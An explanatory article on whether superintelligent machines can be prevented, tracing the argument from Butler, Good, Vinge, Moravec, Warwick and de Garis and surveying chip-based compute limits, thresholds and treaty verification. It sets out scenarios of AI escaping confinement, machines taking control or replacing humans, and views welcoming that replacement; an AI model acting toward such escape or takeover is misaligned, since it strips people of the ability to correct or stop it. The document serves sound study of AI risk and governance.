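# Can Superintelligent Machines Be Prevented? Growing Computing Power, Loss of Human Control and the Replacement of Humanity

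## The argument, its terms and where it came from

A superintelligence is a machine, so far hypothetical, that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Since the 1980s, some scientists have argued that nobody can prevent such machines from being built. They say computing power is getting cheaper so fast, and has so many other uses, that no government could withhold it from everyone who might want to build one. They argue that people would then lose control of the machines or be replaced by them. Some of these scientists call that outcome the worst catastrophe that could befall humanity, while others see it as progress past a species that has reached its limits.

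### The argument in five steps

Writers put the case in different ways, and few of them set out every part of it. In full it runs as follows.

1. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially, that is, by a constant factor in each equal period, like savings at compound interest.
2. Enough computing power, together with software that people can find, yields superintelligence.
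3. Falling costs, and competition between states and between companies, put the necessary computing power beyond the reach of any authority, so attempts to prevent superintelligence fail.
4. Attempts to confine a superintelligence, once someone has built it, fail too.
5. Humans therefore lose control of the machines, or the machines replace them.

Anyone can check step 1 against hardware prices. Step 2 is harder to test because it combines two claims, that there will be enough computing power and that someone will find the software, and a person can accept the first and doubt the second. Step 3 is about politics and step 4 about engineering.

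The argument works only if all five steps hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole argument only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The overall chance of losing control of machines could be higher, because people might also lose it in other ways, for instance by handing over so much work and judgement to ordinary AI systems that they could no longer take it back.

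Loss of control here means a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems and cannot regain that power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a slightly broader definition that includes cases in which regaining control is possible but extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts their definition, adds that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, because people might survive but be permanently marginal.

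Facts about chips or treaties cannot settle whether step 5 describes a catastrophe, so people can accept all five steps and still disagree about whether to resist. The philosopher John Leslie, in *Risking human extinction* (1999), lists the total replacement of humans by computers among the threats to the species and remarks that some people think it desirable.

### The terms

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation available or used. A few chips working for a year can do as much calculation as many chips working for a month, just as a small heater running all night can use as much energy as a large one running for an hour.

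The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have decimal places. Working out the price of 1.5 kilograms of apples at $3.20 a kilogram takes one. The largest training runs, in which an AI system learns from data, probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues. If all eight billion people alive each did one such multiplication every second without rest, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

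Price-performance is how much calculation a dollar of hardware buys. If the money that bought one kilogram of rice last year buys two this year, the price-performance of rice has doubled. Step 1 is a claim only about the price-performance of hardware.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computing power a system needs to reach a given ability. For example, someone looking up a name in an alphabetical telephone directory of a million names will read half a million on average if they start at the first page and check every entry. With a better method, the same reader can find the name in about twenty looks, by opening the book in the middle, seeing which half the name must be in, and repeatedly halving what remains.

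Both kinds of progress lower the price of an ability, and their effects multiply, because

cost of an ability = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar.

Suppose that FLOP per dollar doubles every two years, and that better methods halve the FLOP needed for a given ability over the same period. The cost of that ability then halves every year. A project that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a million in ten years, and an authority that had been watching for billion-dollar projects would have to watch for million-dollar ones. The rates are invented, but the example shows why step 3 depends on more than the price of chips. Even if hardware stopped getting cheaper, the cost would keep falling as long as researchers found better methods.

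The important words in the definition of superintelligence are "nearly every". A pocket calculator beats anyone at long division but can't plan a holiday or calm an angry customer. A superintelligence would do all three better than the people who are best at them.

### Two meanings of containment

Writers on this subject use "containment" to mean either prevention, which is stopping anyone from building a superintelligence, or confinement, which is keeping an existing superintelligence from acting outside limits that people have set. A failure of prevention does not by itself weaken confinement.

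So step 3 can be true while step 4 is false, if nobody can prevent the machines from arriving but their builders can control them. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge reports that the engineer Eric Drexler held roughly this view. Drexler expected superhuman intelligence in the near future and thought that people could confine it, examine its results and use them safely.

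The opposite combination is just as coherent. It may be impossible to confine a superintelligence but possible for governments to keep anyone from assembling the hardware to make one. People who want a ban on safety grounds usually believe something like this, since a ban that cannot work is pointless and there is much less reason to ban a machine that its owners can reliably confine.

The two questions are connected in one way. If prevention fails, many groups may build such machines, and confinement then has to work for all of them, including careless and malicious ones. A method that succeeds in one well-run laboratory would refute step 4 as a claim about what is possible, but it would not by itself make step 5 false.

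### Butler, Turing and Good

The idea that machines will replace people is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer, Samuel Butler, applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to machinery. He later reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

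Butler traces machines from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, and remarks that they have developed much faster than plants or animals ever did. He suggests that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. He argues that people are making their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that humans will eventually be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans. Butler expects the machines to be kind masters because they will need people to build, feed and repair them, which makes their interests and ours inseparable. He recognises the weakness in this argument, which is that the dependence lasts only until machines can reproduce without help, and machines were already making other machines in 1863.

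Butler's remedy is to destroy every machine at once. If this is impossible, he argues, then our servitude has already begun. This is an early form of step 3, but it rests on need rather than price, because people cannot give up machines they have come to depend on. Readers have never agreed on how far he was joking. In the same letter he praises the coming machines as "glorious creatures" without jealousy or avarice and calls for war to the death against them, so both answers to the value question are present from the start. Butler does not explain how a machine might come to think. He offers only an analogy with evolution and a timescale of "the course of ages".

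In 1951 Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, wrote that once machine thinking had started it would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Turing cited Butler's *Erewhon* for the point. The choice is slightly odd because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes, the machines in the novel never take control.

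Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, supplied the mechanism that Butler lacked. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that he thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. Good based his cost estimate on the brain, whose cortex he took to have about ten billion neurons, but said the estimate might be too high because electronic parts would run about a million times as fast as neurons. His guess for the date was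 1978. He also wanted the world to end up with a single such machine, controlled by the United Nations.

Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) put the idea in the form people still quote. Good opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, defined as one far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition,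 as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The condition matters because Good is relying on the machine itself to tell people how to control it.

Good's reasoning makes step 2 much easier to satisfy. Instead of finding the software for a superintelligence, people need only find the software for a machine somewhat better than they are at designing machines, and machines can do the remaining design work. But this leads to an explosion only if the machines' ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them, which Good assumes without argument in his famous passage. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine's ability on some scale, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If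 every redesign adds at least as much as the last, there is no such limit. Good had raised the possibility of a ceiling on machine intelligence in 1962 and judged it unlikely.

His dates, 1978 and then the end of the twentieth century, by which he had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not, were wrong. This is evidence that he misjudged how hard the early stages would be, especially the lizard, but it doesn't affect the reasoning about later stages.

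In 1998 Good wrote a short autobiographical note, in the third person, for an award from a computing society. According to Barrat, who got a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Good now suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence of 1965 should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over. The evidence is a single note that nobody read out at the ceremony, but its content is clear enough. Good had made the best-known case for building the machine, but he now accepted step 3 and no longer expected the machine to save anyone.

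### Where the positions divide

Five positions on the argument are now in play, and each accepts or rejects it at a different place.

- Nobody can prevent superintelligence, because cheap computing power and rivalry will defeat any ban, as Vinge, the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis have argued in their different ways.
- Governments can prevent it by limiting access to the advanced computer chips it would require, which makes step 3 false.
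- More computing power will not produce it, because intelligence of that kind depends on something that extra calculation does not supply, and so the argument breaks at step 2.
- Replacement by more intelligent machines would be no loss, a view that the roboticist Hans Moravec expressed by calling such machines our heirs.
- Superintelligence will come, but people can steer it, either by confining it or by shaping what it aims at, so that steps 4 and 5 do not follow from step 3.

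## The case that superintelligent machines cannot be prevented

People who hold this position usually begin by estimating when a computer will match a brain. They assume that a brain's work amounts to some number of calculations a second and that computers get faster at a steady rate.

### How long until a computer matches a brain

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, based his estimate on vision because of a result that surprised AI researchers in the early 1970s. Their programs could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when the researchers connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, the machines took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Moravec explains that evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while people have been reasoning abstractly for perhaps a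 hundred thousand. He concludes that brains are much better at seeing than at algebra, so vision is a better guide to how much work a brain can do.

He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye that picks out edges and movement, because he could compare it with robot vision programs that do a similar job. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match the retina's work and speed, which an average supercomputer could do in 1993. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave ten trillion calculations a second, the speed of ten thousand such supercomputers combined.

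For most of the century, according to Moravec, machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years. A thousandfold improvement is three tenfold improvements in a row, so each tenfold improvement takes about 6.7 years. Closing a gap of ten thousand takes four of them:

4 × 6.7 years ≈ 27 years.

On these figures, a single supercomputer would match a brain in about 2020. Moravec predicted only that this would happen in less than fifty years. He expected everyday robots to take longer, reaching the brain power of a reptile between 2000 and 2010 and that of a human between 2030 and 2040. The delay matters for prevention because an authority can hope to know where all the brain-level machines are while only supercomputers can match a brain, but not once everyday robots can too.

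The estimate can be badly wrong without changing the date much. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, de Garis multiplies the brain's 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each and 10 signals a second to get 10^16 bits a second. If one bit counts as one calculation, this is a thousand times Moravec's figure, but at Moravec's rate it moves the date only from 2020 to 2040. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe. If so, the computers of the time might have been ten billion times too weak. At Moravec's rate, even that gap would close in about 67 years, around 2060.

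This tolerance for error is the best feature of the argument from hardware, but it depends entirely on the rate of improvement continuing. Vinge recognised that it might not. He thought that if engineers could not automate the increasingly complicated work of designing chips, progress in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

Moravec (1978) had made a similar estimate fifteen years earlier in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. He estimated that the part of the brain that handles vision does the equivalent of 10,000 retinal operations a second, while a typical computer took two minutes to do one. He converted 10,000 a second to 3 million an hour instead of 36 million, so he calculated that the computer was about 100,000 times slower than human vision, when the correct result is 1.2 million times. He assumed that the visual part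 is a tenth of the brain. With the multiplication corrected, the whole brain does the work of about 12 million typical computers, each performing a million steps a second. That is 12 trillion steps a second, very close to the figure he published in 1993. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both estimates scale up from the retina, so both would be wrong if the rest of the brain works differently.

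His forecast of the pace was less steady. In 1978 he estimated that matching the brain would take ten thousand supercomputers costing ten million dollars each. He said the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years, so he expected one ten-million-dollar machine to be enough by the start of the twenty-first century. In 1993 his estimate was still ten thousand supercomputers. He had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power about tenfold, and the supercomputer he used for comparison was only about ten times faster than the one he had used in 1978, although his own rate implied it would be a thousand times faster. He then adopted a slower rate of improvement and a later date.

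Moravec knew that hardware alone would not be enough. In 1993 he thought that conventional AI had solved about a millionth of the problem, and he expected faster progress from robotics, where engineers would add abilities a few at a time, in roughly the order that animals acquired them. He thought people could find the software because intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses, birds and mammals each became fairly intelligent after their ancestors had diverged, which suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on one very improbable accident. This is good evidence about the intelligence of an octopus or a crow, but weaker evidence about the kind that designs computers, which has appeared only once. Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

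### Why a ban would fail

Vinge lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhumanly intelligent being. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better computers, and because hardware had improved steadily for decades, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

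A ban is harder to write because there are several routes to superintelligence. A government could close every AI laboratory and still leave engineers free to improve networks, portable computers and decision-making tools, all of which Vinge counts as steps towards superhuman intelligence. He calls this intelligence amplification, thinks it is probably easier than building a mind from nothing, and observes that most of the people doing it don't recognise it as such. A law against it would have to forbid a good deal of ordinary computing. But intelligence amplification may not produce superintelligence. Vinge thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks in any written intelligence test, which is far short of greatly exceeding the best human minds at nearly everything.

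His main argument is that people would gain too much by ignoring a ban. He writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", using "Singularity" for the point at which superhuman intelligence arrives and existing ideas about the future stop working. He thinks progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Advances in automation bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages, he argues, that forbidding them merely ensures that "someone else will get them first".

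A town that forbids its shops to open on Sundays faces the same problem. If the next town has no such law, customers drive there, and the first town loses the trade without reducing Sunday shopping. This gives the council a reason to repeal the law, or not to pass it in the first place.

The comparison also exposes a gap in Vinge's argument. If every town within a hundred miles passed the same law, Sunday shopping would continue only if some town cheated or people sold from their garages. Likewise, if every government bans superintelligence, "someone else" has to be a government breaking its word or a private group working without permission. Vinge doesn't say which he means. A government might well cheat, but this depends on how easily the others could catch it. A private group would need enough computing power, and whether it could get that depends on the price of hardware.

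Moravec had made the same case in 1978 in evolutionary terms. He argued that societies compete like organisms and that those that expand fastest eventually dominate. If the United States alone halted technological development, it would soon be defeated by the Soviet army or outcompeted economically by its trading partners, and the ideals behind the decision would matter as little as those of a religious cult.

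He also considered a halt by the whole human race, which he called an "evil and unlikely miracle". He thought it would almost certainly lead to extinction, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would strike a species too weak to cope. This is a reason not to want a worldwide halt, but it is not evidence that a halt would fail. It also applies to giving up technological progress in general. A world that banned only superintelligence could still make vaccines and track asteroids, though perhaps less well than with a superintelligence's help.

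### Intelligence and rank

Warwick (1997), then a professor at Reading University, was less interested in when the machines would come than in what would follow. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article for the *Times Higher Education*, he argues that humans are in charge of the other animals because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. He predicts that machines will become more intelligent than people, who will then lose the only advantage that put them in charge. He tells readers to prepare for slavery, with human farms and perhaps human pets.

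He adds that the machines need not be conscious or think as people do. A chess program, for example, can win without enjoying chess. Proving that no machine could ever have feelings would therefore not weaken his position.

The weak point in his argument is the idea that intelligence alone decides rank, and one of his own examples counts against it. He imagines the birth of a human with a thousand times normal brain power and says that the rest of us could drown the newcomer in the Thames at night. The less intelligent side wins easily because it has the numbers and acts first. To outrank humans, a superintelligence would therefore also need some way of affecting the world and some protection against people who want to get rid of it.

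Warwick sees part of this. He says that an intelligent network with no physical means of action could only take over banking, share dealing and trade, though that is already a lot, and he worries about what would happen if people gave such a network weapons. His example is an automatic defence system that launches missiles or pilotless fighters without waiting for a human. An intelligent version might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy has a similar system, and the side with the more intelligent system would win.

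He gives the same answer to the suggestion that people could always switch the machines off. A country that turned off its automatic defences during a confrontation would leave itself exposed. Nobody could switch off the Internet, he argues, because it is too big and people depend on it too much. Butler had argued in 1863 that people cannot give up machines they need. Warwick adds that a rival would benefit if they tried. In his account, competition leads people to hand power to the machines, just as Vinge thinks it will lead people to build them.

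### Armies and the missing world state

Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains himself, gave the most political version of the argument. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them as a brain does. He expected the main political question of the twenty-first century to be whether humans or "artilects" (artificial intellects, his word for superintelligent machines) should be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on it.

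In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989, De Garis (1990) doubted that anyone would stop the work. He argued that only a world state would be strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban on developing artilects beyond an agreed point. He expected the machines to become possible in twenty to fifty years, between about 2009 and 2039, and thought a world state unlikely to exist by then. Without one, he argued, each military power would say that it couldn't risk stopping in case the other side built more intelligent robot soldiers, so the funding might continue "until it is too late".

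He compares AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about the consequences when they first heard that the uranium atom could be split. He says the atomic bomb at least has the great advantage, from a human point of view, of being stupid, and people decide when to use it. An artilect that can redesign itself might change its attitude to people in ways they could not predict or even understand.

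Military uses strengthen the argument because they raise the stakes for governments. Banning a profitable technology makes a country poorer than its neighbours, which some countries would accept to avoid a catastrophe, but a country that gives up a decisive weapon may cease to exist. Military work is also secret, so each side has to guess what the other is doing, and a cautious general will tend to overestimate the other side's progress.

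Yet de Garis did not think prevention was impossible in principle. In the same article, he says that the danger from artilects is a strong reason to set up a "skeleton world government" within a generation, and that global telecommunications and a developing world language might make this less naive than it sounds. He claims only that the government will probably come too late. He also assumes that only a world state could enforce a ban, and anyone who believes in arms treaties will reject that assumption.

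By 2008 de Garis had changed his mind and expected a global government by the middle of the century. He predicted that the opponents of artilects, whom he calls Terrans, would seize it in a coup and begin killing the Cosmists, the people who wanted to build artilects. The Cosmists would be prepared, and the resulting war would kill billions. In this later forecast, the authority that was missing in 1990 exists and people make a determined attempt at prevention, but roughly half of humanity opposes it. His evidence for an even split comes from votes he took at the end of his own talks, and people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a fair sample of humanity.

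Economic pressure had also become more important in his account. He thought the artificial brain industry would become the largest in the world, which would make it very hard to stop. He expected China and the United States to be the main military rivals, and thought neither defence ministry could let the other get ahead. In another essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis writes that the rise of the artilect "will probably be inevitable" and predicts that people will spend hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brain-based computing within ten to twenty years. Even now, the world economy produces less than that in a year. The pressure he describes could be real at a small fraction of that sum, but the figure does not help in judging how strong it is.

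### What makes the machines possible and what makes them certain

Vinge writes that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He argues that it can happen, mainly because hardware is improving, and that it will happen because of competition. Moravec and de Garis combine the two arguments in a similar way, presenting a curve of rising computing power and then describing the rivals who will use it.

Rising computing power alone does not make superintelligent machines inevitable. People have known how to walk on the Moon since 1969, but nobody has done so since 1972, by which time the United States had won its race with the Soviet Union and the programme had become hard to pay for. Even with computers fast enough to run a superintelligence, people would still have to choose to build one and persist when others objected. In 2008 de Garis noted that the best supercomputers were already close to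 his estimate of the brain's processing rate but were still far from intelligent by human standards.

Competition gives groups a motive to build a superintelligence, but the price of hardware limits how many can afford to. Suppose that each group able to build one has a 90% chance of choosing not to, and that the groups decide independently. If only three groups can afford it, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.9³, or about 73%. If falling hardware prices raise the number to fifty, the chance drops to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, even though each group is as cautious as before.

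Real groups do not decide independently. Three governments that watch one another closely might all refrain because each can see the others refraining, or all rush ahead because one has started. The outcome depends on trust, inspection and how much a winner would gain, and faster computers do not determine any of these.

The argument therefore depends more on competition while the machines are expensive. As long as only a few states or companies can pay for one, they could in principle agree to stop, and the reason to think they won't is their rivalry. Once the machines are cheap, rivalry matters much less, because a single enthusiast with no rivals could build one. Vinge's strongest statement, that even a ban by every government would fail, is most convincing if the machines are cheap. How soon they become cheap depends on how fast the requirements for building one fall.

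The argument from competition is also in tension with step 4, the claim that nobody can confine a superintelligent machine. A rival's lead is frightening only if the rival will benefit from it. A general who is sure that a superintelligence would obey nobody has no reason to want one before the enemy does, or to envy an enemy who gets one first. If everyone believed step 4, they would have much less reason to race to build such a machine.

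Vinge implicitly answers this. He talks about every advance in automation, and each is useful on its own, so people could build a superintelligence without ever deciding to, by repeatedly making something slightly better than last year's machine. He expects the decisive event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who cause it. This gradual version of the argument survives the general's objection because no single step looks like the one to refuse. But it holds only if the dangerous step is hard to recognise in advance. If there were a clear warning, such as a known level of ability beyond which machines became uncontrollable, governments would know where to draw the line.

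In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec predicts that voters will tax robot companies, write laws into the robots' characters and forbid anyone to become vastly more than human while remaining on Earth. Those who want unlimited growth must leave for space, because "freely compounding superintelligence" is too dangerous for the planet. In 1978 he had described societies that must keep up or die, but here he describes people who allow the machines to exist and decide where they may live.

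Even so, rivals may well keep going, and de Garis has good reasons for expecting it. But unlike a claim about the speed of a chip, the competition claim is a forecast about politics, which people could prove wrong by changing how they deal with one another.

### Who argues this in 2026

Parts of the argument now come from people who build AI. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI. He writes that humanity is entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and is about to receive almost unimaginable power. He thinks it is deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough to use it.

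Quartz, the business news site, interprets the essay as arguing that the prize is so attractive, and its strategic value so obvious, that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down, however large the risks. Vinge made a very similar argument in 1993. The argument depends on competition, not on the price of computing power.

Amodei accepts less of the argument than Vinge did, however. He calls only the passage inevitable, and he describes it as a test that people might pass. He is among those who want to steer the machines, and he agrees with Warwick and de Garis only on step 3.

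His testimony is valuable because he knows first-hand what it is like to run an AI company while others are trying to overtake it, which the professors of the 1990s did not. But it is also less reliable because he has an interest in the conclusion, since a company building a dangerous technology looks more reasonable if someone else would have built it anyway. Quartz makes this point by describing his podium as "built out of venture capital".

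It also matters how many people in his position think the same, because a widely shared prediction can help bring about what it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. If the head of each AI company believes that the others will continue whatever happens, each has a reason to continue, and their behaviour will then seem to confirm that belief.

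## The case that limits on computer chips can prevent them

To prevent superintelligence, governments must be able to withhold something its builders need. The oldest proposal was to withhold knowledge, and a later one was to withhold all fast computers. Most advocates of chip limits today would restrict only large collections of the specialised chips used to train AI systems.

### Withholding knowledge

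Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had helped to design its processors. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, and thought this would make intelligent robots possible. He feared intelligent robots, genetically engineered organisms and microscopic machines because all of them might copy themselves and get out of control. He rejected escape into space and defensive technology, and concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant that people would have to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

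Joy made such a drastic proposal because he saw nothing to withhold except knowledge. Building nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, both rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought small groups would need only knowledge to use the new technologies. This also made his proposal hard to enforce. He noted that inspectors struggle when forbidden work looks like permitted work, and the new technologies did not divide clearly into military and commercial uses. He expected enforcement to require inspections on an unprecedented scale and to meet strong resistance over the loss of privacy.

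The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argues that the developments are inevitable and recommends ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of trying to stop them. In the Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he says that stopping them is not feasible, "at least not without adopting a totalitarian system". He adds that giving up broad areas of knowledge would hold back defences, since computer viruses can be controlled only because many people know how they work. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he calls giving up technological advance "economic suicide", an argument close to Vinge's about competition.

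The warning about totalitarianism is a strong objection to Joy's proposal if anyone with the right ideas and a home computer could build a superintelligence, because a government would then have to watch everyone who owned a computer. The objection is much weaker if the work takes equipment that few people own. A government can control who runs a nuclear reactor, for example, without spying on the general public.

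### Withholding fast computers

Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, agreed that nobody can stop knowledge from spreading. He thought that once researchers got close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could finish the work. The program might even be short, since all of a person's DNA would fit on an audio CD. He estimated that the part making people more intelligent than chimpanzees might come to 0.01 megabytes, less than a small photograph. But this small size is a poor guide to how hard the program would be to find, because those changes took millions of years to evolve.

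Berglas argued that chips are different because making them takes large teams, very pure silicon and extremely precise machinery, so nobody can do it in a garage. He therefore proposed banning the production of faster chips, and compared this to controlling nuclear fuel. A crude atomic bomb is relatively easy to build with plutonium in hand, but plutonium is very hard to make, and he thought this was why people were still alive.

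Berglas saw that people could get around his plan with existing computers. He guessed that a machine 10,000 times as fast as a desktop computer would match a brain, and someone might reach that speed by linking ordinary machines together. Ideally, he thought, governments would also destroy existing processors and make new ones weaker. He suggested returning to roughly the desktop computer of 1990, which he thought could do nearly everything useful except run video games with detailed graphics. He hoped this would delay superintelligent machines by a few decades or centuries.

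Almost no government would accept this, since it would mean giving up smartphones and modern weather forecasts. But his main idea, that chips are easier to control than software, has become more practical since 2008. Companies now train their leading AI systems on specialised chips, using more of them than any household owns, so a government could restrict those chips without restricting other computers.

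### Why AI chips are easier to find

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on limiting computer chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. They consider the plan practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them to train a leading system.

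Few companies can make such chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan dominates the most advanced manufacturing, with Samsung and Intel as its only rivals, and that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. The most advanced factories also depend on the Dutch company ASML for machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. An authority that watched these factories could count new chips as they left, but it could not count programs this way because anyone can copy a program in seconds.

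Most AI chips, weighted by performance, then go to a small number of large data centres. These are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity, which utilities already meter, and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance.

However, electricity use is a better clue to the largest projects than to smaller ones. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what 120 American homes use. Yet BLOOM required 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training altogether. Ansari also notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that nobody has published a study of how often they would raise false alarms.

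All these proposals concentrate on training because it takes far more chips than running the finished system. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government therefore has a much better chance of stopping a dangerous AI system before it exists.

### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which rules or bans apply. To find out how close a project is to the threshold, an inspector multiplies three numbers:

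training FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, while training below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

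If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, which is realistic, sixteen of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The limit on chips thus supports the limit on training, because the owner of the largest permitted private cluster would have to run it for years to break the ban.

Scher and colleagues say nobody knows where danger begins, and they chose a low limit of 10^24 operations because a threshold that is too high could be disastrous. Some models that were close to the best in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, had taken about four times as much computation to train. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models but could not train new ones on that scale.

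The threshold is an imperfect measure of what a system can do. Ansari describes how a developer could train a small model to imitate a large one, giving it similar abilities with much less computation. Adapting a finished model to a new task usually takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. A model may also give better answers when it is allowed to compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. A low threshold provides some margin for these methods but does not prevent them.

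### How inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the United States and China might check on each other. Inspectors would locate the AI chips, set aside sites too small to matter, and check that the remaining sites were not running a forbidden training project.

The simplest way to locate chips is for inspectors to count them in data centres and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors could do this now if governments let them in. Future chips could also report their own positions by answering signals from computers at known places. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes a hundredth of a second, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several computers narrow down its position. However, an owner who extracted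 the chip's secret digital key could fake the replies, so the chip has to protect that key.

Inspectors could then check what the chips were used for. A data centre with 1,000 H100s provides 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner can prove what the chips were doing for 700,000 of those hours, the other 20,000 are enough for about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of the amount that MIRI's treaty forbids. The inspectors could conclude that the site had not broken the ban by itself that month. To test the owner's records, they could repeat a sample of the declared work in another data centre that both countries trust, though Scher and Thiergart admit that this is a demanding requirement.

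They think limits on the connections between chips are especially promising. Chips training a model constantly exchange large amounts of data, but a chip answering users' questions sends out only a little text. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but restrict their connection to the outside world. The owner could still sell answers from an existing model, but could not easily combine these chips with thousands of others to train a new one.

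Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they examine need years of research before anyone can use them. They remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. If there is no technical way to verify what a chip is doing, an inspector can check it on site. But governments would then have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

### What a treaty would require

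The idea of a treaty limiting computing power predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

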